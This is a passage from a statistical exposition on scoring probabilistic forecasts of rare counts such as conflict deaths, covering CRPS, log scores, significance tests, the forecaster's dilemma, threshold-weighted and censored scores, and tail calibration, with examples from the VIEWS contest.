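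The classifier's settings were chosen by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the probabilities rank violent cell-months above quiet ones. Halving every probability would leave this measure unchanged, so it cannot detect miscalibration. A proper score such as the log score would have tested both the ranking and the probabilities.

They trained a global model for the whole grid and local models for six regions, then combined the two. The global and combined models performed about equally well, and the local models were slightly worse. The table compares the global model's CRPS with two benchmarks.

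| Year | Global hurdle model | All-zero | Past 12 months with neighbours | Hurdle model's lead over all-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1444 | 0.1473 | 0.0144 |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1154 | 0.1068 | 0.0144 |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1319 | 0.1230 | 0.0139 |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9398 | 0.9279 | 0.0152 |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1375 | 1.1311 | 0.0101 |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2236 | 0.2499 | 0.0089 |

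The model beat both benchmarks every year. From 2018 to 2020, it improved on the all-zero forecast by 10% to 12%. Only about 1% of cell-months had any deaths, so a forecaster who could not tell which cells were at higher risk would have improved on the all-zero forecast by at most about 1% on average. The model must have placed much of its probability where violence was likely.

The all-zero forecast had a smaller average absolute error than the model's single-number forecasts in three of the six years. This is unsurprising because the median is the best single-number forecast under absolute error, and it is zero wherever peace is more likely than violence. The model's advantage came from the rest of its predicted distributions.

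Over the six years, the correlation between the global model's average CRPS and the number of deaths was 0.99998. For the all-zero forecast it is exactly 1, since the two quantities are proportional. The model's correlation is almost as high because, as the table shows, its score stays about 0.01 below the all-zero score, which itself varies nearly tenfold. The yearly CRPS therefore measures how deadly the year was, not whether forecasters became better or worse.

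Average ranks give a different result. Mittermaier and colleagues ranked the global model and five benchmarks by CRPS in each country, then averaged the ranks. The all-zero forecast came first and the model came fifth. Of the 80 countries, 32 had no deaths in any test year. In such a country, the all-zero forecast is perfect, and the model's few nonzero draws put it last even if its CRPS is only a tiny fraction of a death higher. The model had the best average rank among countries with violence, but restricting a comparison to those countries creates other problems.

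### Twelve draws or a thousand?

The hurdle model has a much better binned log score for 2018 than the past-12-months benchmark (0.068 against 0.859, where lower is better), but almost all of the benchmark's score comes from having only 12 draws.

With one artificial draw in each of the eleven bins, the base-2 penalty for a forecast of $m$ zeros when the outcome is zero is

$$-\log_2\frac{m+1}{m+11}.$$

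When every draw is zero and no deaths occur, the penalty is 0.014 with 1,000 draws, 0.127 with 108 and 0.823 with 12. The 12-month benchmark therefore receives a penalty of 0.823 even when it forecasts peace perfectly, and about 99% of cell-months are peaceful. Using fewer draws also lowers the largest possible penalty, from 9.98 with 1,000 draws to 4.52 with 12, but this matters only in the rare cell-months with deaths.

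When Hegre and colleagues increased the benchmark's draws to 1,000 before scoring it, its score for the same year was 0.08. The hurdle model still scores lower, but by about 0.01 instead of 0.79. The score of the neighbours benchmark, which has 108 draws, also falls, from 0.177 to 0.08. Evaluators should therefore give all forecasts the same number of draws before comparing their scores.

### What the simulation measures

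The differences in CRPS were small, so Mittermaier and colleagues asked what a difference of this size means. For each test year they simulated 157,320 cell-months, the number in the real grid. Between 1,277 and 1,683 of these had deaths, as in the real data, and they based the death tolls on past counts below 1,000.

They gave each violent cell-month a "perfect" forecast of 1,000 draws from a Poisson distribution centred on the actual count, and gave every other cell-month an all-zero forecast. They then degraded the forecasts in two ways. To lower what they call accuracy, they swapped a share of the forecasts for violent cell-months with all-zero forecasts from randomly chosen peaceful ones. To add noise, they moved the centres of the Poisson distributions by up to 50 deaths in either direction.

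| Simulated year | CRPS at 100% accuracy | CRPS at 10% accuracy | Increase per 10-point loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.007 | 0.172 | 0.018 |
| 2023 | 0.010 | 0.252 | 0.027 |

These figures are for forecasts without noise. In the real data, the best of the three hurdle models beat the best benchmark by an average of 0.007 a year. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude from the simulation that this improvement was not random variation.

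In the simulation without noise, a CRPS difference of 0.007 corresponds to about three or four points of accuracy, or roughly 50 violent cell-months in a year. With the most noise, the same loss of accuracy changes the CRPS less than half as much, so a lead of 0.007 would represent a larger improvement.

It also shows why the all-zero forecast does well. A forecast that places violence in the wrong cell incurs two penalties, one in the cell where deaths occur without warning and one in the peaceful cell that received the warning. The all-zero forecast is penalized only for missed deaths, though in every violent cell-month. In this simulation, it would therefore score about as well as a forecast that correctly predicts the place, month and approximate death toll for half of all violent cell-months and confidently places the other half in the wrong cells.

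But the "perfect" forecasts are centred on outcomes that no forecaster could have known. Even an ideal forecaster knows only the probabilities, so the ideal CRPS must be well above 0.007, and the simulation cannot show how close the hurdle models came to that ideal. The simulated data also exclude the extreme death tolls that dominate the real scores and that put the best model's actual CRPS outside the simulated range in 2021 and 2022.

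The simulation also does not measure sampling error, which is how much the difference between two forecasters' scores would change if different wars had happened by chance. A lead of 0.007 could be a substantial improvement in accuracy this year and still disappear next year. To estimate sampling error, an evaluator needs the difference between the two scores in each period.

### Comparing forecasters in pairs

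Two forecasters of the same series face the same surprises, so much of the variation in their scores cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Diebold and Mariano proposed a test based on these differences in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the score of forecaster B minus that of forecaster A in period $t$, averaged over all places. If $\bar d$ is the average of $d_t$ over $T$ periods, the test statistic is

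$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac1T\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\gamma_l\right)}}.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the estimated variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_l$ is the estimated covariance between differences $l$ periods apart. If the two forecasters have the same expected score, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples.

The covariances account for dependence over time, as when one unforeseen war affects several months' scores. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, evaluators usually set $L=h-1$, which would be 13 months for the longest VIEWS horizon. Averaging over places before calculating the variance accounts for dependence between neighbouring cells. An evaluator who treated all 157,320 cell-months in a year as independent could greatly overstate the evidence.

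In the contest's past windows, all twelve months of a year share one forecast origin. A simple and cautious approach is to treat each year as one observation and ignore covariances between years. With six years, the average difference in CRPS between two forecasts should be more than 2.57 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. The table applies this test to the published yearly CRPS values. A positive difference favours the first forecast in each pair.

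| Comparison | Average difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By country: past 12 months against all-zero | 7.48 | 2.54 | 2.9 |
| By country: Poisson at last value against all-zero | −101.3 | 104.9 | −1.0 |
| By grid cell: global hurdle model against all-zero | 0.0128 | 0.0011 | 11.9 |
| By grid cell: global hurdle model against past 12 months with neighbours | 0.0117 | 0.0052 | 2.3 |

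The hurdle model's tiny lead over the all-zero forecast is far better established than the Poisson benchmark's huge deficit, which comes almost entirely from 2023. When one period accounts for nearly all of a difference, it determines both the average difference and the standard error, so the ratio of the two is close to 1 or −1 however large the difference is.

The evidence that the hurdle model beats the neighbours benchmark is weaker. The model led in all six years, but half of its total lead comes from 2023, when the benchmark's draws still included the extreme count of October 2022. The conclusion of Mittermaier and colleagues is therefore well supported for the all-zero forecast, but only plausible for the neighbours benchmark, the strongest simple alternative.

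Six observations are very few, and wars that last for years make them less independent than the calculation assumes. The normal approximation also requires the differences to have a finite variance. If a forecaster assigns some probability to a death toll of 100,000 and such a month occurs, one difference can exceed all earlier ones combined. Evaluators should therefore publish the differences for each period alongside the test, so readers can see whether one period produced the result.

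### Skill scores

A skill score expresses the improvement on a reference forecast as a proportion. If $\bar S$ is a forecaster's average penalty and $\bar S_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's, then

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\bar S}{\bar S_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse. The percentage improvements given earlier are skill scores with the all-zero forecast as the reference.

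A weak reference can make almost any forecast look good. At the country level, the all-zero forecast has a skill of 64% relative to the Poisson benchmark but −15% relative to the past-12-months benchmark. Evaluators should use the strongest simple forecast as the reference, and choose it before they see the results.

Skill also depends on the order of averaging. Calculated from six-year average scores, the past-12-months benchmark has a skill of 13% relative to the all-zero forecast. Its yearly skill ranges from 60% in 2019 to −2.5% in 2022 and averages 25% over the six years. The 13% figure gives most weight to the deadliest years, while the 25% figure weights every year equally.

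Averaging yearly skill values can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Each year's score is divided by the all-zero forecaster's score, which is the number of deaths, so errors in deadly years count for less. A forecaster could therefore improve the expected result by understating the chance of a deadly year. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Dividing the forecaster's long-run average score by the all-zero forecaster's avoids most of this problem, and for a fixed set of outcomes it ranks forecasters in the same order as their average scores do.

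Skill is also undefined in cells with no deaths if the all-zero forecast is the reference, because the reference score there is zero. An evaluator who averaged skill over the grid would have to omit those cells, which make up most of it.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Transforming both the forecast and the outcome before scoring them also reduces the influence of the largest counts. Bosse and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend considering this for infectious diseases, where case numbers differ greatly between places and can grow exponentially. They replaced each count $y$ with $\log(y+1)$ and calculated the CRPS of the transformed forecasts. The resulting score roughly measures relative error and reflects how well a forecaster predicted an epidemic's growth rate.

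Applying the transformation to forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub changed the ranking of the models. It increased the penalty for missing the start of a rise in cases relative to that for failing to predict the fall after a peak.

For counts, the transformed CRPS is a weighted version of the original sum:

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\log\!\Big(\frac{k+2}{k+1}\Big)\,\big(F(k)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le k\}\big)^2.$$

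The weight is 0.69 at threshold zero, 0.10 at nine and 0.001 at 999. The weights are positive and fixed in advance, so the score remains proper. The all-zero forecaster's penalty becomes $\log(y+1)$, which is 0.69 for one death and 11.7 for 116,000 deaths. The extreme cell of October 2022 would count 17 times as much as a cell with one death, instead of 116,000 times.

But the transformation does not remove the all-zero forecaster's advantage when events are rare. The limit on the ideal forecaster's improvement applies at every threshold, so it holds under any positive weights. In the artificial series, the expected transformed CRPS is 0.283 for the ideal forecaster, 0.297 for the negative binomial, 0.343 for the all-zero and 0.425 for the Poisson. The Poisson forecaster is 24% worse than the all-zero forecaster, compared with 9% on the original scale, because its main error is in its probability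 of zero and the transformation gives threshold zero the largest weight.

Hegre and colleagues point out that adding 1 before taking the logarithm is also arbitrary. The choice of constant has a large effect when most counts are zero. Adding 1 gives threshold zero 1.7 times the weight of the next threshold, while adding 0.1 would give it 3.7 times the weight.

The greatest drawback of a logarithmic scale for conflict forecasts is that large wars count for much less in the score. A forecaster who is certain of 1,000 deaths when 10,000 occur misses by 9,000, yet gets the same transformed score, 2.3, as one who is certain of none when nine occur. The earlier VIEWS contest used this scale, but Hegre and colleagues returned to the original counts for 2023/24, partly because they expected this to reward teams willing to forecast more than zero.

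Since both versions are proper, the choice of scale affects only how imperfect forecasts compare. A relief agency that plans supplies by the number of people affected has good reason to prefer the original scale, while an analyst who wants small conflicts to influence the result would choose the logarithmic scale. If a ranking changes between the two scales, the evaluator should check whether a few very large counts are responsible.

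## How can forecasts of rare large counts be scored fairly?

In the artificial series, the negative binomial forecaster gives a count of 15 or more about eighty times its true probability, yet the ordinary scores barely penalize the error. The thresholds from 14 upward, which cover these counts, contribute less than 0.0001 to this forecaster's expected CRPS of 0.876. Only 0.00003 of that is a penalty for the error, since the ideal forecaster would incur the rest too. The penalty is so small because the CRPS squares the error in each cumulative probability, and the difference between 0.0036 and 0.00005 is already small. The log score is more sensitive, but the wrong probability of 15 or more still accounts for only about 2% of the forecaster's excess over the ideal log score.

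Scoring only the periods in which a disaster happened rewards forecasters for always predicting disaster. An evaluator who cares about disasters is therefore better off using the ordinary scores.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose that each month a place has a 1% chance of 100 deaths and a 99% chance of none. One forecaster gives these probabilities, and another predicts 100 deaths with certainty every month. The table shows their CRPS over 100 months, one of which has 100 deaths.

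| Forecast of 100 deaths | Month of the massacre | Each quiet month | Average of all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 99 |

An evaluator who scored only the month of the massacre would prefer the second forecaster. In that month, a forecaster who gives the deaths probability $q$ has a CRPS of $100(1-q)^2$, which is lowest at $q=1$ whatever the true risk. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after disasters has to choose between stating honest probabilities and getting a good score.

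The problem affects every proper score. If the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, and the true distribution is $g$, the forecast with the best expected score is

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\sum_k w(k)\,g(k)}.$$

Scoring only the counts of 8 or more means setting $w(y)=1$ for those counts and 0 for the others. In the artificial series, a forecaster then scores best by issuing, every period, the true distribution of counts given that the count is at least 8. An alarmist who did this would average a CRPS of 0.59 in the periods with such counts, against 7.10 for the ideal forecaster. Over all periods, the alarmist would average 7.36 and the ideal forecaster 0.85.

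Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each came from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean $\mu$ that varied from case to case, and together the outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knew $\mu$, the unconditional forecaster always issued the standard normal distribution, and the extremist added 2.5 to the mean of the perfect forecast.

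| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist wins in the last two columns because extreme outcomes are partly due to chance. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast has an average centre of 0.67, since most of the excess came from chance variation around $\mu$. The extremist's average centre is 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. When the simulation made outcomes highly predictable, the perfect forecaster won even on the extreme cases, so the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hardest to predict.

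This distortion also appears with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, an autoregression with time-varying coefficients and volatility scored best. They then scored only the tenth or so of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. For growth, a simple autoregression with fixed coefficients came first on every measure. Lerch and colleagues write that it also came first for inflation, but in their own figures a four-variable model with fixed coefficients came first in three of the four comparisons. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models even appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, a strong sign that the selection had distorted the scores.

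The same bias affects a simple comparison of averages. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes a supermarket that groups products by units sold and compares each group's average forecast with its average sales. Even with ideal forecasts, the best-selling group will usually look under-forecast, and products that sold nothing will look over-forecast because no sales forecast can be below zero. In the artificial series, the forecaster who knows which periods have extra zeros forecasts a mean of 5 in all the others. The counts of 8 or more average 8.9, so this forecaster seems to have missed by 3.9 despite using the true distribution. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead. When the periods are grouped this way, those with a forecast mean of 5 have an average count of 5.

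Training a model with extra weight on extremes can cause a similar distortion. In *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) trained a neural network more heavily on cases that start from an extreme value. They report that this makes the network overestimate the probability of extreme events, an error they correct afterwards by recalibrating the network's PIT values.

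### Ranking conflict models where violence occurred

The conflict ranking by Mittermaier and colleagues has a mild form of this problem when it includes only country-years with recorded deaths. The table gives mean ranks by CRPS, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Mean rank, all country-years | Mean rank, country-years with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Global hurdle model | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| All-zero | 2.08 | 3.24 |
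| Past 12 months with neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 |
| Past 12 months | 2.38 | 3.55 |
| Poisson at last value | 2.60 | 4.24 |
| Draws from the past 20 years | 4.85 | 3.91 |

Mittermaier and colleagues compare forecasts only in country-years with violence, arguing that performance matters most there. This is less harmful than scoring only the violent cell-months, because most cells are peaceful even in a violent country-year, and the comparison still penalises false alarms in those cells. But it leaves out false alarms in every country that stayed peaceful all year.

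For example, suppose a country has a 10% chance of a violent year, and in such a year 2% of its cell-months have deaths. The true probability of deaths in a cell-month is then 0.2%, but a forecaster judged only on violent years does best by stating 2%, ten times the true probability. If every violent cell-month has the same death toll, the 2% forecast has a CRPS 16% worse than the all-zero forecast over all years. In the violent years alone, it scores better than both the all-zero forecast and the true probability.

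The restricted ranking therefore can't establish that the hurdle model is the best forecast for a user who doesn't yet know where violence will occur. The model's lead over the benchmarks in average CRPS across all cells is better evidence for it. The restricted ranking can help show where that lead arises, since the model tended to do better than the benchmarks in countries that turned out to be violent. Even in those countries, the result depends on the score, because the model's mean rank by the interval score was 2.58, close to the all-zero forecast's 2.68.

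The selection does little harm in a country where violence is practically certain, since a forecaster could have predicted that the country would be selected. This suggests that a fairer comparison would select countries by what was known at the forecast origin, such as whether there were any deaths in the previous 12 months. It would keep the countries where fighting then stopped, and so penalise false alarms there.

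### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

To emphasise large counts without rewarding exaggeration, an evaluator can score every period and put the weight on the thresholds of the CRPS. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed this threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011. For counts, it is

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \sum_{k\ge0} w(k)\,\big(F(k)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le k\}\big)^2.$$

The CRPS on a logarithmic scale is one such score, and the CRPS also stays proper with any other non-negative weights fixed in advance. To judge forecasts of counts of at least $r$, the evaluator sets $w(k)=1$ for $k \ge r-1$ and 0 below, because the term at $r-1$ scores the probability of a count of at least $r$. The usual formula for continuous variables starts at $r$, so applying it directly to counts would omit that term and ignore the difference between $r-1$ and $r$.

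Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, showed that the threshold-weighted CRPS is an ordinary CRPS after a transformation of the forecast and the outcome. With the weights above, the evaluator replaces every value below $r-1$ with $r-1$. For a forecast made of $m$ draws $x_1,\dots,x_m$, with $v(x)=\max(x,r-1)$, this gives

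$$\text{twCRPS} = \frac1m\sum_i |v(x_i)-v(y)| - \frac1{2m^2}\sum_i\sum_j |v(x_i)-v(x_j)|.$$

The VIEWS organisers could therefore score forecasts of large death tolls with their existing software. To judge counts of 100 or more, they would first replace every forecast draw and every observed outcome below 99 with 99.

### The censored likelihood score

The log score has a similar variant, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011. Their censored likelihood score treats all counts below $r$ as a single outcome:

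$$\text{CSL}(F,y) = \begin{cases} -\log F(r-1), & y<r,\\ -\log f(y), & y\ge r. \end{cases}$$

They also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which is zero when $y<r$ and otherwise uses the forecast distribution given a count of at least $r$:

$$\text{CL}(F,y) = -\log\frac{f(y)}{1-F(r-1)}, \qquad y\ge r.$$

Holzmann and Klar (2016) explain in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that the censored score is the conditional score plus the log score for whether the count reaches $r$. The table gives the expected scores for the artificial series with $r=8$, and its last two columns add up to the censored likelihood.

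| Forecaster | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood | At least 8 or not | Size, given at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.0501 | 0.158 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Negative binomial | 0.0504 | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| Poisson | 0.0511 | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.059 |
| All-zero | 0.0511 | infinite | infinite | undefined |
| Alarmist | 1.3102 | infinite | infinite | 0.035 |

Both tail scores rank the ideal forecaster first and heavily penalise the alarmist. The conditional score in the last column rates the alarmist as highly as the ideal forecaster because it ignores the probability of reaching 8, so an evaluator shouldn't use it alone. The split also shows where the other forecasters go wrong. The negative binomial forecaster gives almost exactly the right probability to counts of at least 8, and nearly all its excess comes from overstating how large those counts will be. The Poisson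 forecaster's excess comes mainly from giving such counts far too low a probability.

The threshold-weighted CRPS barely separates the forecasters. The ideal forecaster scores only 1.9% better than the all-zero forecaster, and the most it could have improved is 2.7%, which is the probability of a count of at least 8. The censored likelihood separates them much better but, like the ordinary log score, can be infinite when the forecast is a set of draws.

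### Other regions and other scores

A tail score should be localising and strictly locally proper. A score is localising if it depends only on the probabilities a forecaster gives to counts in the region of interest. A localising score is strictly locally proper if only forecasters with the right probabilities throughout that region achieve the best expected score. Holzmann and Klar proved that the threshold-weighted CRPS has both properties for a one-sided region, such as all counts from 8 upward.

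When the score focuses on a band of counts, such as 10 to 100 deaths, its transformation moves lower counts to the bottom of the band and higher ones to the top. The score therefore also depends on how a forecaster divides the probability outside the band between events with fewer than 10 deaths and events with more than 100. Allen and colleagues show that the evaluator can avoid this by moving all counts outside the band to the same point.

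De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extended this idea to strictly proper scores in general. They published the full paper in 2026 as *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) summarises the procedure, which has two steps:

1. Replace every outcome outside the region of interest with a single label, and give that label all the probability that the forecast puts outside the region.
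2. Apply the original score to the shortened list of outcomes.

Applying the log score to the censored forecast gives the censored likelihood. Applying the quadratic score gives a tail score that stays finite even when the forecast assigned zero probability to the observed count. De Punder and colleagues report that censoring preserves more information than conditioning on the region of interest, and that it gave tests more power in their simulations.

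The same theory is useful for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's forecasts of when a river will reach the major flood level. These forecasts run for seven days, so a later flood is known only to be more than seven days away. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, score such forecasts with threshold-weighted versions of the CRPS and the log score. They also prove that quantile forecasts can be scored in this way but mean forecasts cannot, because the mean depends on when the later floods occur.

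### Upper quantiles and the user's costs

Some users need only a number to prepare for, such as how many beds to keep ready. The quantile score, or pinball loss, judges a forecast quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ by

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q), & y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y), & y<q. \end{cases}$$

Users can choose the quantile level to reflect their costs. If a missing bed costs 19 times as much as an idle one, the number of beds that minimizes expected cost is the 95% quantile, since $0.95/0.05=19$. At a cost ratio of 999 to 1, it is the 99.9% quantile. The table gives the forecasters' upper quantiles and expected quantile scores in the artificial series.

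| Forecaster | 99% quantile | Score | 99.9% quantile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 0.091 | 12 | 0.012 |
| Negative binomial | 11 | 0.102 | 19 | 0.018 |
| Poisson | 4 | 0.317 | 5 | 0.179 |
| All-zero | 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.999 |

The ordinary CRPS hardly penalised the negative binomial forecaster's long tail, but at the 99.9% level the tail raises the forecaster's score by 55%. A user with these costs would pay for seven unnecessary beds in almost every period.

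Zens and Bijak used upper quantiles to evaluate their forecasts of asylum applications, because too few places for applicants can cause a humanitarian crisis, while too many mainly waste money. They calculated the quantile score at the 95% level and an upper-tail score that integrates the quantile score over levels from 90% to 99.9%. They compared 57 models with one that treats each country separately and assumes constant volatility. For forecasts one month ahead, the best model in each country improved the CRPS by about 10% on average. The average improvement was about 25% in the 95% quantile score and 23% in the upper-tail score. For France, the three figures were 35%, 62% and 62%.

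These gains are probably overstated. Zens and Bijak chose the best model for each country and score using the same 100 months they used to calculate the gain. The comparison model was also one of the 57 candidates, so no gain could be negative. Choosing models this way is especially risky in the tail, because only about five of 100 outcomes should exceed a correct 95% quantile. Still, the best model often changed with the score. For Hungary, the best model by CRPS had no common factors linking it to other countries, while the best at the 95% level had five. A government that plans for surges should therefore not choose its model by the CRPS alone.

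Threshold weights can also reflect the consequences of forecast errors. The weight $w(k)$ represents how important it is to know whether the count will exceed $k$. A clinic that can treat 20 patients a week would put most of its weight on $k=20$. An agency that needs more supplies for every additional victim would weight all high thresholds equally.

The Brier score at each threshold still puts little weight on very low-cost precautions against rare events. Lerch and colleagues describe using the log score for the same yes-or-no forecast instead.

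### Choosing the threshold in advance

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. The negative binomial forecaster has a better expected threshold-weighted CRPS than the all-zero forecaster when the weight is on counts of 8 or more, but a slightly worse one (0.02448 against 0.02442) when the weight is on counts of 9 or more. It overstates the probability of a count of 10 or more by a factor of 2.2, and ruling an event out scores better than overstating its probability more than twofold. An evaluator who mistakenly started the sum one threshold too late would get the reversed ranking.

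An evaluator who tried several thresholds after seeing the outcomes could therefore find one that favours almost any forecaster. The threshold should be based on the user's needs, such as a hospital's capacity, or on data from before the test period. It may differ between places and change over time, as long as it depends only on information available when forecasters issue their forecasts. For example, an evaluator could set a higher threshold for a country with a recent war.

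The threshold also has to be low enough for some outcomes to reach it. In 20 years of monthly data, the artificial series averages about 6.4 counts of 8 or more, 1.5 of 10 or more, and 0.01 of 15 or more. One compromise is a weight that rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect and unconditional forecasters had threshold-weighted scores of 0.018 and 0.019 with a sharp threshold at the top 5% of outcomes. With a gradual weight centred on the same value, their scores were 0.053 and 0.062, a much clearer difference. However, the gradual weight includes more ordinary outcomes, so the scores are less informative about the extremes.

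### What tail scores lose in power

Concentrating a score on the tail discards most of the evidence. With the ordinary CRPS or log score, a Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level needs about 40 periods to have an 80% chance of detecting that the negative binomial forecaster is worse than the ideal one. With the weight on counts of 8 or more, the test needs about 840 periods (70 years of monthly data) using the threshold-weighted CRPS and about 1,070 (90 years) using the censored likelihood. These sample sizes are based on a normal approximation.

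Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores are worth this loss. If one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test compares their likelihoods, which is essentially what the ordinary log score does. They also simulated cases in which neither forecast was correct and found no consistent advantage for weighted scores.

In some of these simulations, the weighted scores favoured the wrong forecast. The data came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the worse forecast had lighter tails than the better one. As the threshold rose, tests with 100 observations increasingly favoured the light-tailed forecast. If no outcome reaches the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put beyond it, and the forecaster who put the least there gets the best score. In the artificial series, five years of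 monthly data have a 20% chance of containing no count of 8 or more. In that case the all-zero forecaster gets a perfect threshold-weighted CRPS. With the weight on counts of 15 or more, the same would happen in 99% of 20-year records.

Holzmann and Klar reply that the argument from the Neyman-Pearson lemma does not apply when a user cares only about large counts and wants to ignore errors elsewhere. They prove that the best test for this purpose uses differences in the censored likelihood. They add that the competing forecasts in these simulations were equally good outside the tail, so ignoring that region could not help.

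Suppose, for example, that a tail specialist forecasting the artificial series gives every count of 8 or more its true probability and puts the rest of the probability on zero. The specialist's ordinary CRPS is 0.953, worse than the negative binomial forecaster's 0.876, and its ordinary log score is infinite because it rules out counts from 1 to 7. However, the specialist does as well as the ideal forecaster on both tail scores. A hospital that has to act only when at least eight patients arrive would be right to choose the specialist, but the ordinary scores would not favor that choice, however much data was available.

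The disagreement is therefore partly about what the user needs. Ordinary scores are better for a general comparison because they use all the evidence. A tail score is appropriate for a decision that depends only on large counts, but the evaluator should also publish the number of outcomes that reached the threshold. Pooling many series increases that number, but the extra outcomes add less evidence when a single war pushes several neighbouring places over the threshold in the same month.

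## Can the calibration of the far tail be tested?

The negative binomial forecaster of the artificial series gives a count of 15 or more a probability of 0.0036, about eighty times the true probability. A long record without such a count would be evidence against this forecast. If a forecast gives an event probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent periods, it implies a chance of $(1-p)^n$ that the event never happens. This chance falls below 5% when $n$ reaches about $3/p$, which here is about 820 periods, or 68 years of monthly data.

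### How many periods does it take?

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. The last column gives the chance that the true series has no such count in the required number of months, which is the chance that the test succeeds.

| Count | Forecast probability | Months without one needed to reject | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 8 | 0.0254 | 117 | 4% |
| at least 10 | 0.0143 | 209 | 26% |
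| at least 13 | 0.0062 | 480 | 82% |
| at least 15 | 0.0036 | 820 | 96% |
| at least 20 | 0.0010 | 3,010 | nearly 100% |

A threshold of 8 is useless because the forecast is almost correct at that count, and a threshold of 20 requires 250 years of data. A threshold of 13 is a good compromise, but an evaluator would have to know the true distribution to know that.

A tail that is too light is much easier to reject. Under the Poisson forecaster, the chance of at least one count of 8 or more in 20 years is 0.2%. The true series almost always has one in that time, and the first is enough to reject the forecast.

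Confirming a small probability takes longer than rejecting a wrong one. An evaluator needs about eight events to estimate a rate to within a factor of two with 95% confidence. At the true rate, observing eight monthly counts of 15 or more would take nearly 15,000 years.

Dependence over time lengthens these periods. If large counts come in runs of three months on average, a record contains only a third as many independent chances to observe a run. Rejecting the same unchanging forecast then takes about 2,460 months, or 205 years. Forecasts issued many months ahead also need longer records, because their errors are dependent even when the forecasts are ideal.

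Pooling many series seems to solve the problem, since the VIEWS grid supplies 157,320 cell-months a year. But wars affect many cells at once. If $N$ series have a correlation of $\rho$ between their exceedances in a given month, they give as much information about the average exceedance rate as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent series. With $\rho=0.01$, a thousand series are worth 91, and no number of series is worth more than 100. The country-level data show how few separate disasters a large dataset can contain. Hegre and colleagues trace the all-zero forecast's ten highest CRPS values over six years to just three countries.

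Even with many series, a pooled test can show only that the tail probabilities are right on average, not that they are right for any one country.

### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define calibration for outcomes above a high threshold $t$. They start from the forecast distribution of the excess, which is the amount by which the outcome passes the threshold:

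$$F_t(x) = \frac{F(t+x)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}, \qquad x\ge0.$$

The excess PIT is $Z_t = F_t(Y-t)$, calculated only when $Y>t$. A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if, for every $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{P(Z_t\le u,\ Y>t)}{E[1-F(t)]} \to u$$

as $t$ rises towards the largest possible outcome. This condition is equivalent to two simpler ones:

$$\text{occurrence:}\quad \frac{P(Y>t)}{E[1-F(t)]}\to 1, \qquad\qquad \text{severity:}\quad P(Z_t\le u \mid Y>t)\to u.$$

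The first requires outcomes to exceed the threshold as often as forecast, and the second requires the sizes of the excesses to match the forecast.

Neither condition is enough alone. A forecaster who makes every tail probability ten times too large still has the right distribution of excesses, and so passes the severity check. The reverse can happen when the true distribution is exponential with a scale that varies from case to case, and the forecaster draws a scale at random from the same range. The average exceedance probabilities are then exactly right at every threshold. But large outcomes mostly occur when the true scale is large, and the forecaster's scale is unrelated to it, so these outcomes exceed the threshold by far more than forecast.

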